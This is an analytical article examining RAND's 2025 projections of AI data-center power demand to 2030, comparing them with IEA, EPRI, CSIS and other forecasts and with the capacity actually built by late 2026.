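# RAND's "AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth": gigawatt projections to 2030

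## The report's two extrapolations and what they assume

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of processors that use a lot of electricity. Training bigger models and serving more users both take more processors, so the industry's need for power has grown. In January 2025 RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (RR-A3572-1), by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim. The report estimates how much the industry's need for power could grow by 2030.

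"AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth" projects how much power the world's AI data centers would need in total, and how much the training of a single leading model would need in one place. The first projection extends the growth in the supply of AI chips, the processors that companies such as Nvidia and Google design for AI work, and gives 68 gigawatts (GW) by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The second extends the growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, and gives as much as 8 GW for one training run by 2030. RAND presents all of these figures as conditional on the trends continuing.

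### Power, energy and the whole building

Power capacity is the most electricity a site can draw at any moment. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Energy is power used over time, so a site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The RAND figures are all for power capacity, which a utility must be able to deliver before a data center can run at full load.

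A data center needs more power than its AI chips are rated to draw. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates the power needed for a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 has a thermal design power (its rated maximum draw) of 700 watts, so the chips alone account for 14.3 MW. Including each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches around it brings the figure to 1,389 watts per chip and 28.4 MW for the cluster, which is its IT power. Operators account for cooling and electrical losses with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the power entering the building to the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, the facility needs about 35.6 MW, some 2.5 times the rating of its chips.

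That factor of 2.5 is the overhead multiplier. It seems accurate, since GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers, according to *AI energy use*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Equipment rarely runs at full capacity, though. At 80% of its IT capacity, the example cluster would draw about 28 MW on average and use 0.25 TWh in a year.

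### From chip supply to 327 GW

The chip-supply extrapolation multiplies the number of AI chips in operation by the power each one needs, including overhead, and assumes that number grows as chip supply grows. The table below shows the resulting series, with the last column calculated from the figures beside it.

| Year | Power for AI data centers | Growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
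| 2020 | 0.4 GW | |
| 2023 | 4.3 GW | 2.2x |
| 2025 | about 21 GW | 2.2x |
| 2027 | 68 GW | 1.8x |
| 2030 | 327 GW | 1.7x |

The figures up to 2025 appear in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which summarizes RAND's findings and credits the 2020 and 2023 values to Patel and colleagues. RAND gave the later figures in its own newsletter, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), along with an estimate that AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 alone. Subtracting that from 21 GW leaves about 11 GW at the end of 2024.

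RAND noted that 10 GW is more than Utah's total power capacity. According to the summary in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, the 68 GW projected for 2027 is close to California's 86 GW in 2022. All the world's data centers together had 88 GW in 2022. RAND called 68 GW almost a doubling of that total, which is right only if the AI capacity is added to the 88 GW.

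The early figures of 0.4 GW and 4.3 GW are almost certainly worldwide, although ITU presents them as American. ITU also calls the 21 GW "more than a fourfold increase from 2023", which makes sense only if both numbers cover the same territory. Patel and colleagues combined a database of more than 3,500 North American data centers with regional estimates for everywhere else, and their totals are worldwide. They expected AI demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025 and to reach about 40 GW by 2026. RAND's series reaches 11 GW at the start of 2025 and, at 1.8x a year, 38 GW in 2026. The two series are so close that they must measure much the same thing.

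The closeness raises another problem, because Patel and colleagues count only IT power, without cooling or electrical losses. IFP, a US think tank that used the same SemiAnalysis figures in its *Compute in America* series, multiplied them by 1.3 to get the power of the whole facility. If RAND's series stays on the IT basis, 327 GW of computing equipment would need between 360 GW (at a PUE of 1.1) and 425 GW (at 1.3) from the grid or on-site generators. The 88 GW comparison has the same ambiguity. Patel and colleagues put the IT power of all data centers at 49 GW in 2023, little more than half of RAND's figure for the year before. Their industry-average PUE of 1.55 would raise that to 76 GW, which closes most of the gap.

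Power more than doubled each year up to 2025, but RAND's figures for later years imply growth of only 70% to 80% a year. The most likely reason is that the later figures are based on what chip factories could plausibly deliver, while the earlier growth reflects a rush of orders from a tiny base. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with the RAND report, uses an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2030. RAND's implied rates are in the upper half of that range. High-end memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor are the hardest parts to scale, and IFP reported expected growth of 30% to 100% a year in the two.

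The choice of growth rate matters most in the calculation because it compounds over five years. From 21 GW in 2025, the total would reach about 160 GW in 2030 at 1.5x a year, the rate at which the chip manufacturer TSMC expected demand for AI chip fabrication to grow. At 1.73x it would reach RAND's 327 GW, and at 2.2x, the pace of 2020 to 2025, it would exceed 1,000 GW. All three rates were defensible in January 2025, but the resulting totals differ by a factor of nearly seven. The 327 GW figure is best read as one estimate within a wide range, and its third digit is not meaningful.

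### From training compute to 8 GW

The second method starts from a single training run. Its power need depends on the compute the run requires, how long it lasts, how much of the chips' theoretical speed the developer manages to use, and how many operations per second each watt buys:

power = training compute ÷ (run length × utilization × operations per second per watt)

A longer training run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs a smaller cluster. According to IFP, OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, but its cluster was only about six times as fast. The smaller increase was possible because the run lasted 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and OpenAI got 33% of the chips' peak speed, up from 20%.

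Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2x annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs. They found that the energy efficiency of leading systems improved by 1.34x a year, and they take the length of the largest runs to have grown by 1.4x a year. Growth rates combine in the same way as the quantities, so dividing 4.2 by both figures gives growth in power of about 2.2x a year. Epoch AI, working with the power-industry research institute EPRI, found the same rate in the historical record of training runs.

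RAND's figures rise faster than that. Training could demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, an eightfold increase in two years, or 2.8x a year. One explanation is that runs cannot keep getting longer. At 1.4x a year the largest would last 16 months by 2030, and IFP notes that beyond about 14 months a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms and start later. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed runs of two to nine months. Once run length stalls, a developer who wants the same growth in compute has to build bigger clusters instead. If run length grows by 15% a year, the middle of the range that Epoch AI expects, the growth in power goes up to 2.7x. If it stops growing altogether, 3.1x. (Epoch AI also allows for the opposite outcome, in which limits on run length slow the growth of compute.)

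Rounding and imprecise dates could also explain the jump from 1 GW in 2028 to 8 GW in 2030. Both numbers look rounded to whole gigawatts, and a 2028 figure of 1.4 GW would bring the rise down to about 2.4x a year. If the dates mean early 2028 and late 2030, the gap is almost three years, and an eightfold rise over that period is roughly a doubling each year. The jump is therefore weak evidence that anyone expected growth to accelerate.

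*Trends in AI Supercomputers* offers a check based on a different kind of data. Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up, and found that power needs doubled about every 13 months. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW. If that trend continues, the largest system would need 2 GW in June 2028, 5 GW in 2029 and 9 GW in 2030. Pilz and colleagues say the 2030 figure matches the RAND estimate.

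The match between the two estimates is weaker than it looks. Pilz and Heim worked on both, so the estimates share ways of thinking as well as some inputs. They also measure different things, since one covers supercomputers and the other covers the training runs done on them. Over the period, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, so a 9 GW machine in 2030 could host a run that needs far less power. The 9 GW figure also depends heavily on its starting point. In June 2024 the leading system in the dataset, one of Meta's, needed 40 MW, and applying the same doubling time to that machine gives just under 2 GW in 2030. The underlying data are thin, by the paper's own account. The dataset covers 10% to 20% of existing capacity, and 85% of its power figures are estimates from chip counts, with one overhead factor of 2.03 for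 all the equipment around the chip and a separate allowance for cooling.

The paper does establish the direction and rough pace of growth in power demand. Each year, chip counts in the leading systems grew by 1.6x and performance per chip by another 1.6x, while efficiency improved by only a third, so the systems needed more power.

### What would have to stay true

The first method depends entirely on chip supply, and London Economics (2025), a consultancy, has argued that supply cannot grow that much. It found that forecasts of US data-center demand already exceed what the world's chip makers could support, given demand from other countries. According to CIO Dive's report on the study, AI chip manufacturing capacity has grown by about 6.1% a year over the past decade, and even at 10.7% a year the industry could support only 63 GW of new data-center demand worldwide through 2030. RAND's path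 from 21 GW to 327 GW adds 306 GW, almost five times as much.

London Economics' 6% growth rate, which would put the RAND figure out of reach, does not describe AI chips. Shipments of data-center GPUs from the three main suppliers rose from 2.67 million in 2022 to 3.85 million in 2023, by IFP's count, and public estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put Nvidia's H100 shipments at 500,000 in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. The 6% looks much more like the growth of chip manufacturing as a whole. AI chips are a small part of that, and manufacturers can shift capacity to them. London Economics also pointed out that developers request grid connections in several places for a single facility. These duplicate requests make utilities' forecasts less reliable, but they do not affect a method that starts from chips.

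A better test is to count the chips that 327 GW would power. With the overhead factors that Pilz and colleagues use, that is about 210 million chips at the H100's 700 watts, or about 100 million at 1,500 watts, the top of the range that Patel and colleagues saw on Nvidia's roadmap. The paper gives a production range of 7.4 million to 144 million chips a year by 2030. Six years of output along those paths would total 25 million to 280 million chips, before any retire (IFP assumes that a quarter retire each year). So chip production could support 327 GW, but only if it grows much faster than the low end of the range.

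The chips must also be installed in buildings that have power. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues argued that a lack of data-center capacity was holding back AI construction. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs (2026) expected only 50% to 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. Such delays don't directly change RAND's estimate, which covers the power data centers would need, not what they would get. But a company that cannot power its chips will eventually order fewer, which will also slow the growth in chip supply.

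Efficiency affects the two methods differently. In the training-compute method, a chip that does twice the work per watt halves the power needed for a given run. In the chip-supply method, efficiency has no direct effect, because the method counts chips and watts, and a 1,000-watt chip draws 1,000 watts however much work it does. More efficient chips would lower the 327 GW only if customers responded by buying fewer of them, and so far customers have bought more. Improving the buildings themselves would also save little, since Pilz and colleagues put the average PUE of AI data centers at about 1.10 in 2025, against an ideal of 1.0.

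Both extrapolations assume enough demand for AI to justify the spending they imply. Pilz and colleagues expect a 9 GW system in 2030 to cost $200 billion in hardware, plus about $10 billion per gigawatt for the facility. At those prices, the 306 GW that RAND's path adds between 2025 and 2030 would cost close to $10 trillion. For comparison, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud business planned to spend more than $100 billion. To support spending on the larger scale, AI products would have to earn far more than they did when RAND published, but neither extrapolation includes a term for revenue.

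The last assumption, which affects only the training figure, is that a run takes place at a single site. RAND notes in its key findings that decentralized training could distribute the power across locations. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described how this could work for a 10 GW run. The design places data centers next to 23 existing gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and links them with 4,800 km of optical fiber.

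Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their results and update their copies before starting the next batch. If the exchange takes too long, expensive chips sit idle. In Epoch AI's design, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second. Light crosses the fiber in 24 milliseconds, so most of the exchange time is spent transmitting the data for a model of 72 trillion parameters. Sending that data in time requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, which would complete the exchange in about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

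This design exists only on paper, and Epoch AI doubts that these plants would have that much spare capacity. The closest precedent it cites is an Nvidia test with a far smaller model, of 340 billion parameters, across two data centers 1,000 km apart. More sites also mean more points of failure, harder engineering and permits from several states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can and to split runs only when they have to, probably at scales above 10 GW. Even so, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as already building linked data centers of about a gigawatt each. Splitting a run would spread the 8 GW across several grid connections without reducing the total. Developers could drop the single-site assumption more easily than any other assumption behind RAND's two figures.

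## Forecasts made by other methods

Most other forecasts for 2030 are far below RAND's 327 GW. Some of the gap exists because forecasters measure different things. One may count a year's electricity use in all data centers, and another only new sites in the United States. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast companies can keep adding AI chips, especially after 2027.

### Electricity use

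The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that models the world's energy system, forecast in April 2025 that data centers would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The model, described in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, starts from industry projections of server shipments and also covers the servers' storage, networking and cooling.

Dividing 945 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 108 GW. That is about a third of RAND's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 108 GW covers all data centers, including those that host websites and company databases, while RAND counted only AI. RAND's figure also measures capacity rather than average draw, and it appears to be for the end of 2030 rather than the whole year. On RAND's path, AI capacity would be about 250 GW in mid-2030.

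The IEA estimated that data centers worldwide had 97 GW of installed capacity in 2024 and used 415 TWh of electricity that year, which is an average draw of 47 GW, or about half of capacity. Part of the gap comes from empty space, because installed capacity is calculated as if each building were full of equipment. For AI servers, the research institute EPRI assumes an average draw of 70% of capacity.

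The agency's 2026 update allows a closer comparison because it separates out AI. IEA (2026) left the total almost unchanged at 950 TWh and attributed 465 TWh to AI-focused data centers. That averages 53 GW, which implies 76 GW of capacity at a 70% load and almost 110 GW at the lower ratio for all data centers. RAND's path is still two to three times as high.

The remaining gap comes from how many AI chips each forecast implies. The IEA expects annual shipments of AI chips to grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year, when companies would add around 20 GW of AI servers a year. RAND's path adds about 24 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, then 86 GW a year from 2028 to 2030. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most 25 GW of servers a year through 2027. RAND's path stays just under that limit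 through 2027, but from 2028 it would require more than three times as much, soon after the first new memory factories could open.

The IEA's forecast may be too cautious. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. It projects that this use will triple by 2030, which requires growth of only about 25% a year. The agency kept its forecast even though leading companies had announced a 75% rise in capital spending for 2026, to $715 billion. It cited shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections, and investors' doubts about returns. If those shortages ease sooner than the industry expects, a forecast based on the industry's shipment projections will be too low.

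The cost of the growth RAND projects is a better argument for the IEA's forecast. The IEA expects its forecast to require $3.9 trillion of data-center investment between 2026 and 2030, and puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, the growth RAND projects after 2025 would cost $12 trillion to $15 trillion, more than the $10 trillion that Pilz and colleagues' prices imply.

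### Chip manufacturing

The 63 GW limit on new data-center demand comes from London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). According to the study, other customers could have to pay for power plants and gas pipelines that data centers never use. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the work, and its interest is a reason to check the arithmetic, which the study shows in full.

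The consultants started from 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023. They assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% after that. This averages 10.7% a year and brings output to 7.9 million chips in 2030. Production from 2025 to 2030 would total about 39 million chips. Each chip needs 1,500 to 1,750 watts, including its share of other equipment and cooling, so together they could use 63 GW. US utilities and grid operators covering 77% of the country's power sector expected data centers to add 57 GW of demand over the same period, which would take 90% of the world's new chips.

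The growth rates undermine the result because they describe chipmaking in general, not AI chips. The 19%, for example, is the growth in sales across the whole semiconductor industry. London Economics International describes the calculation as a "sanity check" on utilities' forecasts, but it can only serve as one if the limit it calculates is a real constraint.

*Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Joule* by Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) of VU Amsterdam, looks at a narrower bottleneck. Most leading AI chips go through a packaging step at TSMC, known as CoWoS, that joins the processor to its memory. Analysts estimated TSMC's capacity for this step at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. This is an increase of 159%, while London Economics International assumed 19% growth for that year. TSMC planned to double capacity again in 2025.

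De Vries-Gao converted wafers into power by working out how many chips each wafer could supply and multiplying by their thermal design power. Nvidia and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024 came to 3.8 GW. The two companies used 57% of the packaging capacity, so the total for all customers would be about 6.7 GW, or 12 GW with the rest of the computing equipment, compared with RAND's 11 GW for the end of 2024. De Vries-Gao then assumed that the equipment runs at 65% of its rating and that cooling and losses add 20%, which gives an average draw of 9.4 GW. If production doubled in 2025 along with packaging capacity, the draw would reach 23 GW by the end of the year. That implies about 29 GW of IT capacity, more than RAND's 21 GW.

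The 2025 figure is probably too high. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips take up more of each wafer, with estimates ranging from 7 to 14 chips per wafer, compared with 29 for the previous generation. At up to 1,000 watts each, the Blackwell chips from one wafer draw 7 to 14 kW, compared with 20 kW for the older 700-watt chips. Doubling the number of wafers would therefore less than double the power. The method also depends on analysts' estimates of one supplier's capacity, and de Vries-Gao did not extend it to 2030. It is most useful for checking the starting point, on which the forecasters largely agree. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centers drew a little under 18 GW on average in 2025, close to the midpoint between de Vries-Gao's 9.4 GW and 23 GW.

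### Planned projects

Another approach is to count the data centers that companies plan to build. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses SemiAnalysis data on individual sites and chip orders. It finds more than 80 GW of US data-center capacity in development that could open by 2030. CSIS adds that these sites could use over 800 TWh a year, although 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh. The 80 GW probably covers only IT power, as in SemiAnalysis's earlier totals, while the 800 TWh also includes cooling.

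Counts of planned projects are too high when they rely on requests for grid connections. A developer can build a data center in two or three years, but new power plants and transmission lines often take longer, so it makes sense to ask several utilities at once and build wherever power is available first. Asking costs little, and the developer usually signs a binding contract only after the utility has given a price and a date. Some contracts then require payment for 50% to 85% of the reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it. Until the developer signs, one facility can appear in several utilities' forecasts. Other requests are speculative, from developers who may never build anywhere. A former Google engineering director quoted by London Economics International put requests at five to ten times the number of data centers under construction.

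In Texas, requests for power by large customers, mostly data centers, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The 230 GW total is not a forecast, and it far exceeds the state's record peak demand of 85 GW.

However, utilities discount early requests when planning, and their combined forecasts look less inflated than the connection queues. The 57 GW of forecasts that London Economics International collected scales up to 74 GW nationwide, close to the SemiAnalysis count, which suggests the national total may be reasonable even if many local forecasts are wrong. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* notes that methods based on connection requests overestimate demand, but that newer forecasts tend to be higher than older ones. EPRI, for example, raised its 2024 estimates of US data-center load in 2030 by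 55% to 65%.

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* converts projected spending into chips and then into power, under three assumptions about how long the investment boom lasts. If it lasts eight years or more, the longest case, US capacity for generative AI grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. That is 66% a year, not far below the 76% that RAND's path implies over the same period. The result depends mostly on the assumed length of the boom. CSIS also calibrated the model with SemiAnalysis data, so the closeness of the 84 GW figure to the 80 GW pipeline is not independent confirmation.

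### The largest training run

The main alternative to RAND's forecast of 8 GW for a single training run is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, which forecasts 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It uses the same basic calculation as RAND but uses a range for each growth rate.

Compute grows 4.2x a year in the central case. EPRI's lower figure for annual efficiency growth, 33%, is the average of the historical rates for a broad set of GPUs (26%) and for nine leading AI chips (40%). Its higher figure, 52%, assumes that developers also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, a one-time change that would double efficiency over five years. The length of training runs has grown 26% to 50% a year, but EPRI expects this growth to slow to 10% to 20% because many runs already last about 100 days.

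The table below applies these assumptions to a run of 80 MW in early 2025, the starting point that best reproduces EPRI's range. (EPRI describes the starting point as around 100 MW.)

| Efficiency growth per year | Run length grows 10% a year | Run length grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.9x a year, 16 GW in 2030 | 2.6x a year, 10 GW in 2030 |
| 52% | 2.5x a year, 8 GW in 2030 | 2.3x a year, 5 GW in 2030 |

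If compute grows more slowly, the low end of the range falls to 4 GW, the same figure that the historical trend of 2.2x a year gives. RAND's 8 GW is well inside the range, but this agreement is little evidence that compute will keep growing at this pace, since both forecasts assume it will.

EPRI considers the high end of its range less likely because developers may respond to limits on the length of training runs by accepting slower growth in compute. Better chips could lead to bigger models instead of lower power use. The forecast leaves out limits on power supply.

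### The forecasts on a common footing

EPRI also expects AI data centers to need more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030, and more than 100 GW worldwide. The table below compares this with the other forecasts of total demand. The last column roughly converts each forecast to worldwide AI capacity, assuming that the United States has between half of the total (as EPRI assumes) and three-quarters (the US share in the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues). Where a forecast gives only an increase, the conversion adds the 11 GW that existed at the end of 2024.

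| Forecast | Covers | Region | Measure | Published figure | Rough AI capacity worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | AI | World | Total capacity | 327 GW in 2030 | 327 GW |
| IEA | All data centers | World | Total energy use | 950 TWh in 2030 | 76–110 GW |
| London Economics International | All data centers, estimated from AI chips | World | Increase in capacity | 63 GW, 2025–2030 | 74 GW |
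| De Vries-Gao | AI | World | Average draw | Up to 23 GW at end of 2025 | 29 GW (IT only, 2025) |
| CSIS, project pipeline | All data centers | US | Increase in capacity | Over 80 GW by 2030 | 120–170 GW, if all for AI |
| CSIS, longest boom | Generative AI | US | Total capacity | 84 GW in 2030 | 110–170 GW |
| EPRI | AI | US | Total capacity | Over 50 GW by 2030 | Over 100 GW |

Much of the gap between RAND's and EPRI's projections comes from their different end dates. One EPRI scenario uses a growth rate of 70% a year, which EPRI attributes to RAND, but reaches only 140 GW worldwide. It starts from 10 GW, roughly the level at the beginning of 2025, and applies five years of growth, ending at the beginning of 2030. RAND's projection would be about 190 GW at that point, and it reaches 327 GW after another year of growth. Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025, when RAND projects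 that capacity will nearly double.

Converting between capacity and electricity use doesn't reconcile RAND's forecast with the IEA's, because RAND expects AI capacity to grow by more than 70% a year from 2025 to 2030, while the IEA expects AI electricity use to grow by about 25% a year. EPRI's other scenarios range from 60 GW, if spending on AI data centers rises by only 5% a year, to 120 GW, if the recent growth in installed computing power continues. London Economics International's limit deserves the least weight. The other forecasts put worldwide AI capacity at very roughly 75 to 170 GW, so RAND's 327 GW requires faster growth than any of them projects.

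A lower total would make an 8 GW training run harder to fit in, but would not rule it out. The largest runs in 2025 used 100 to 150 MW, little more than 1% of the world's AI capacity. If that capacity were 100 GW, a single 8 GW run would take 8% of it, and several companies would probably want one at the same time, while also needing power to serve their users.

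## What had been built by late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought enough AI chips by the end of 2025 to need about 30 GW of power. RAND's projection for that date, the end of its first year, was 21 GW. Most of the gap exists because the two figures include different things.

### From chip sales to gigawatts

Epoch AI starts from quarterly sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their thermal design power, then multiplies by 2.5 to account for overhead, a figure based on a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 servers. The count leaves out smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract retired chips, but neither omission should change the total much. The sales figures are a bigger source of error, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database have a 90% confidence interval that extends about 1.5-fold in either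 direction.

The chips alone account for 11.8 GW of a total of 29.6 GW, according to a Stanford report that Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) summarizes. Multiplying the chips' power by 1.8 would give RAND's 21 GW. That multiplier is too low for a whole facility, and slightly low even for IT power, since the H100 cluster that Patel and colleagues analyzed needed almost twice its chips' rated power before cooling. The right multiplier is uncertain, though. The documentation for *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's draw at roughly twice its chips' rated power, which would give 24 GW.

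The 30 GW also includes chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of operations per second. Companies had bought about 20 million of these by the end of 2025 and, if installation takes one quarter, had about 16 million in operation. Leaving out the last quarter's chips removes 20% of the computing power but a smaller share of the electricity, because the newest chips do more work per watt. At recent growth rates, that share would be about 14%, or 4 GW, which leaves 26 GW.

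All of these figures describe rated capacity, which is higher than actual use, although Business Today reports the 29.6 GW as power that data centers "were using". Running 30 GW at full capacity for a year would use 263 TWh. That is more than half of the 485 TWh that the IEA attributes to all data centers in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. At the 70% load that EPRI assumes, 26 GW of installed capacity would draw about 18 GW. RAND's figures are also for capacity, so the lower draw doesn't count against them.

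### The total in 2026

No one seems to have published an exact total for AI's power use in late 2026. Epoch AI describes mid-2026 use as "tens of gigawatts" and comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. That is too vague to test RAND's projection of about 38 GW at the end of the year.

Growth in computing power allows a better estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so power would have grown by a factor of 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or roughly 1.86. Starting from 30 GW, that growth rate gives about 41 GW in mid-2026 and 56 GW at the end of the year. The table below makes the same adjustments for both years, using a PUE of 1.1 to 1.25 to convert facility power to IT power.

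| Measure | End of 2025 | End of 2026, at recent growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's path | 21 GW | 38 GW |
| Chips sold, facility power | 30 GW | 56 GW |
| Chips installed, facility power | 26 GW | 48 GW |
| Chips installed, IT power | 21–23 GW | 38–44 GW |

RAND's projection was about right for both years if it covers only IT power, as its closeness to the SemiAnalysis figures suggests, and too low if it covers whole facilities. Either way, the build-out had at least kept pace with the projection by late 2026.

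A count of data centers gives an even higher but less reliable total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd large sites Epoch AI was tracking in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies 44 million worldwide, while growth of 2.6x a year from 20 million gives only about 32 million by July. The 12 million figure seems to include sites still under construction, which would make the implied total too high.

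London Economics International estimated that new demand through 2030 could not exceed 63 GW, but chips sold in 2026 alone would need about 26 GW. The firm's growth rates imply worldwide output of 5.6 million chips in 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter, according to Epoch AI, or 3.2 million at an annual rate. London Economics's starting count covered only GPUs, not TPUs.

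### The growth still needed

Capacity has to grow 1.6x a year to get from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 327 GW at the end of 2030. From RAND's own starting point of 21 GW, it would have had to grow 1.73x a year. Even from the higher start, growth at a constant rate would require companies to add 124 GW in 2030 alone, about four times the capacity of all the chips they had bought by the end of 2025.

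Recent growth has been fast enough for RAND's projections. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This rate is for new chips, but when sales grow steadily, the total in operation eventually grows at about the same rate. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4, to account for the 40% annual gain in efficiency, gives growth in power of about 1.8x a year.

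OpenAI's data centers show how far computing power and electricity can diverge. The company reported 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, an increase of nearly tenfold. Over the same two years its computing power grew about 17-fold, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each H100-equivalent therefore needed about 1.9 kW at the start and 1.1 kW at the end. (The estimate of computing power relies partly on OpenAI's power figures, so it isn't an independent measurement of efficiency.)

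If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, computing power has to grow by about 2.3x a year for electrical capacity to grow by 1.6x, so growth in computing power has little room to slow from 2.5x. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so Rubin could lift growth in computing power again. Its effect on electricity demand will depend on how many chips Nvidia sells and how much power each one draws.

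Memory is the more immediate limit. The 26 GW of facility power added in 2026 corresponds to 21 to 24 GW of IT equipment. That is close to the 25 GW a year that analysts cited by the IEA think memory production can support through 2027. If sales level off at that rate, the total would still reach about 85 GW at the end of 2027, above the 68 GW RAND projected. Companies would then need to add about 80 GW a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach 327 GW, and nothing built so far shows that they can.

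### Gigawatt sites

The largest data centers have grown faster than the total. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI built in Tennessee, was the largest in September 2026, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures are estimates of the power the sites can already draw. Epoch AI also gives a rounder figure of 1.1 GW for New Carlisle, which is about what the site would need with cooling and electrical losses included.

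More power doesn't always mean more computing. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle about 820,000, because the two sites use different chips. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. These rates equal 3.3x and 2.3x a year, and their ratio is again about 1.4.

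If the power of the largest site doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, it would reach 8 GW in the spring of 2029. At the slower pace that Pilz and colleagues measured, a doubling about every 13 months, it would reach 8 GW around the start of 2030. The ten-month trend is a poor guide to 2029 because it covers little more than two years and a handful of record-holders. Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.4 times the computing power of Colossus 2. With the usual improvement in efficiency, it would need about 2 GW, less than the 2.7 GW that the ten-month trend predicts.

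Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-center program, shows how much of the planned capacity is still to come. Epoch AI reported that in April 2026 Stargate had 0.3 GW running at Abilene, Texas, and six more US sites under construction, with a projected total of more than 9 GW by 2029. By November, Abilene had reached 824 MW of IT power. None of the other six US sites had working chips when Epoch AI last recorded their status, between February and April. Epoch AI expected a site in the United Arab Emirates to open in December 2026 and the first of the six, Shackelford in Texas, to start up in January 2027. Stargate would have to grow about 2.2x a year from Abilene's November level to reach 9 GW by the end of 2029.

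### The power of one training run

RAND expected that training could demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028, and a site of that size existed about two years earlier. But RAND's figure is for a single training run, and developers also use gigawatt sites for experiments and for serving customers. Some sites have several tenants, such as Colossus 2, which serves SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. Epoch AI also counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (usually within 10 km) and share an owner or operator, even if no network links them.

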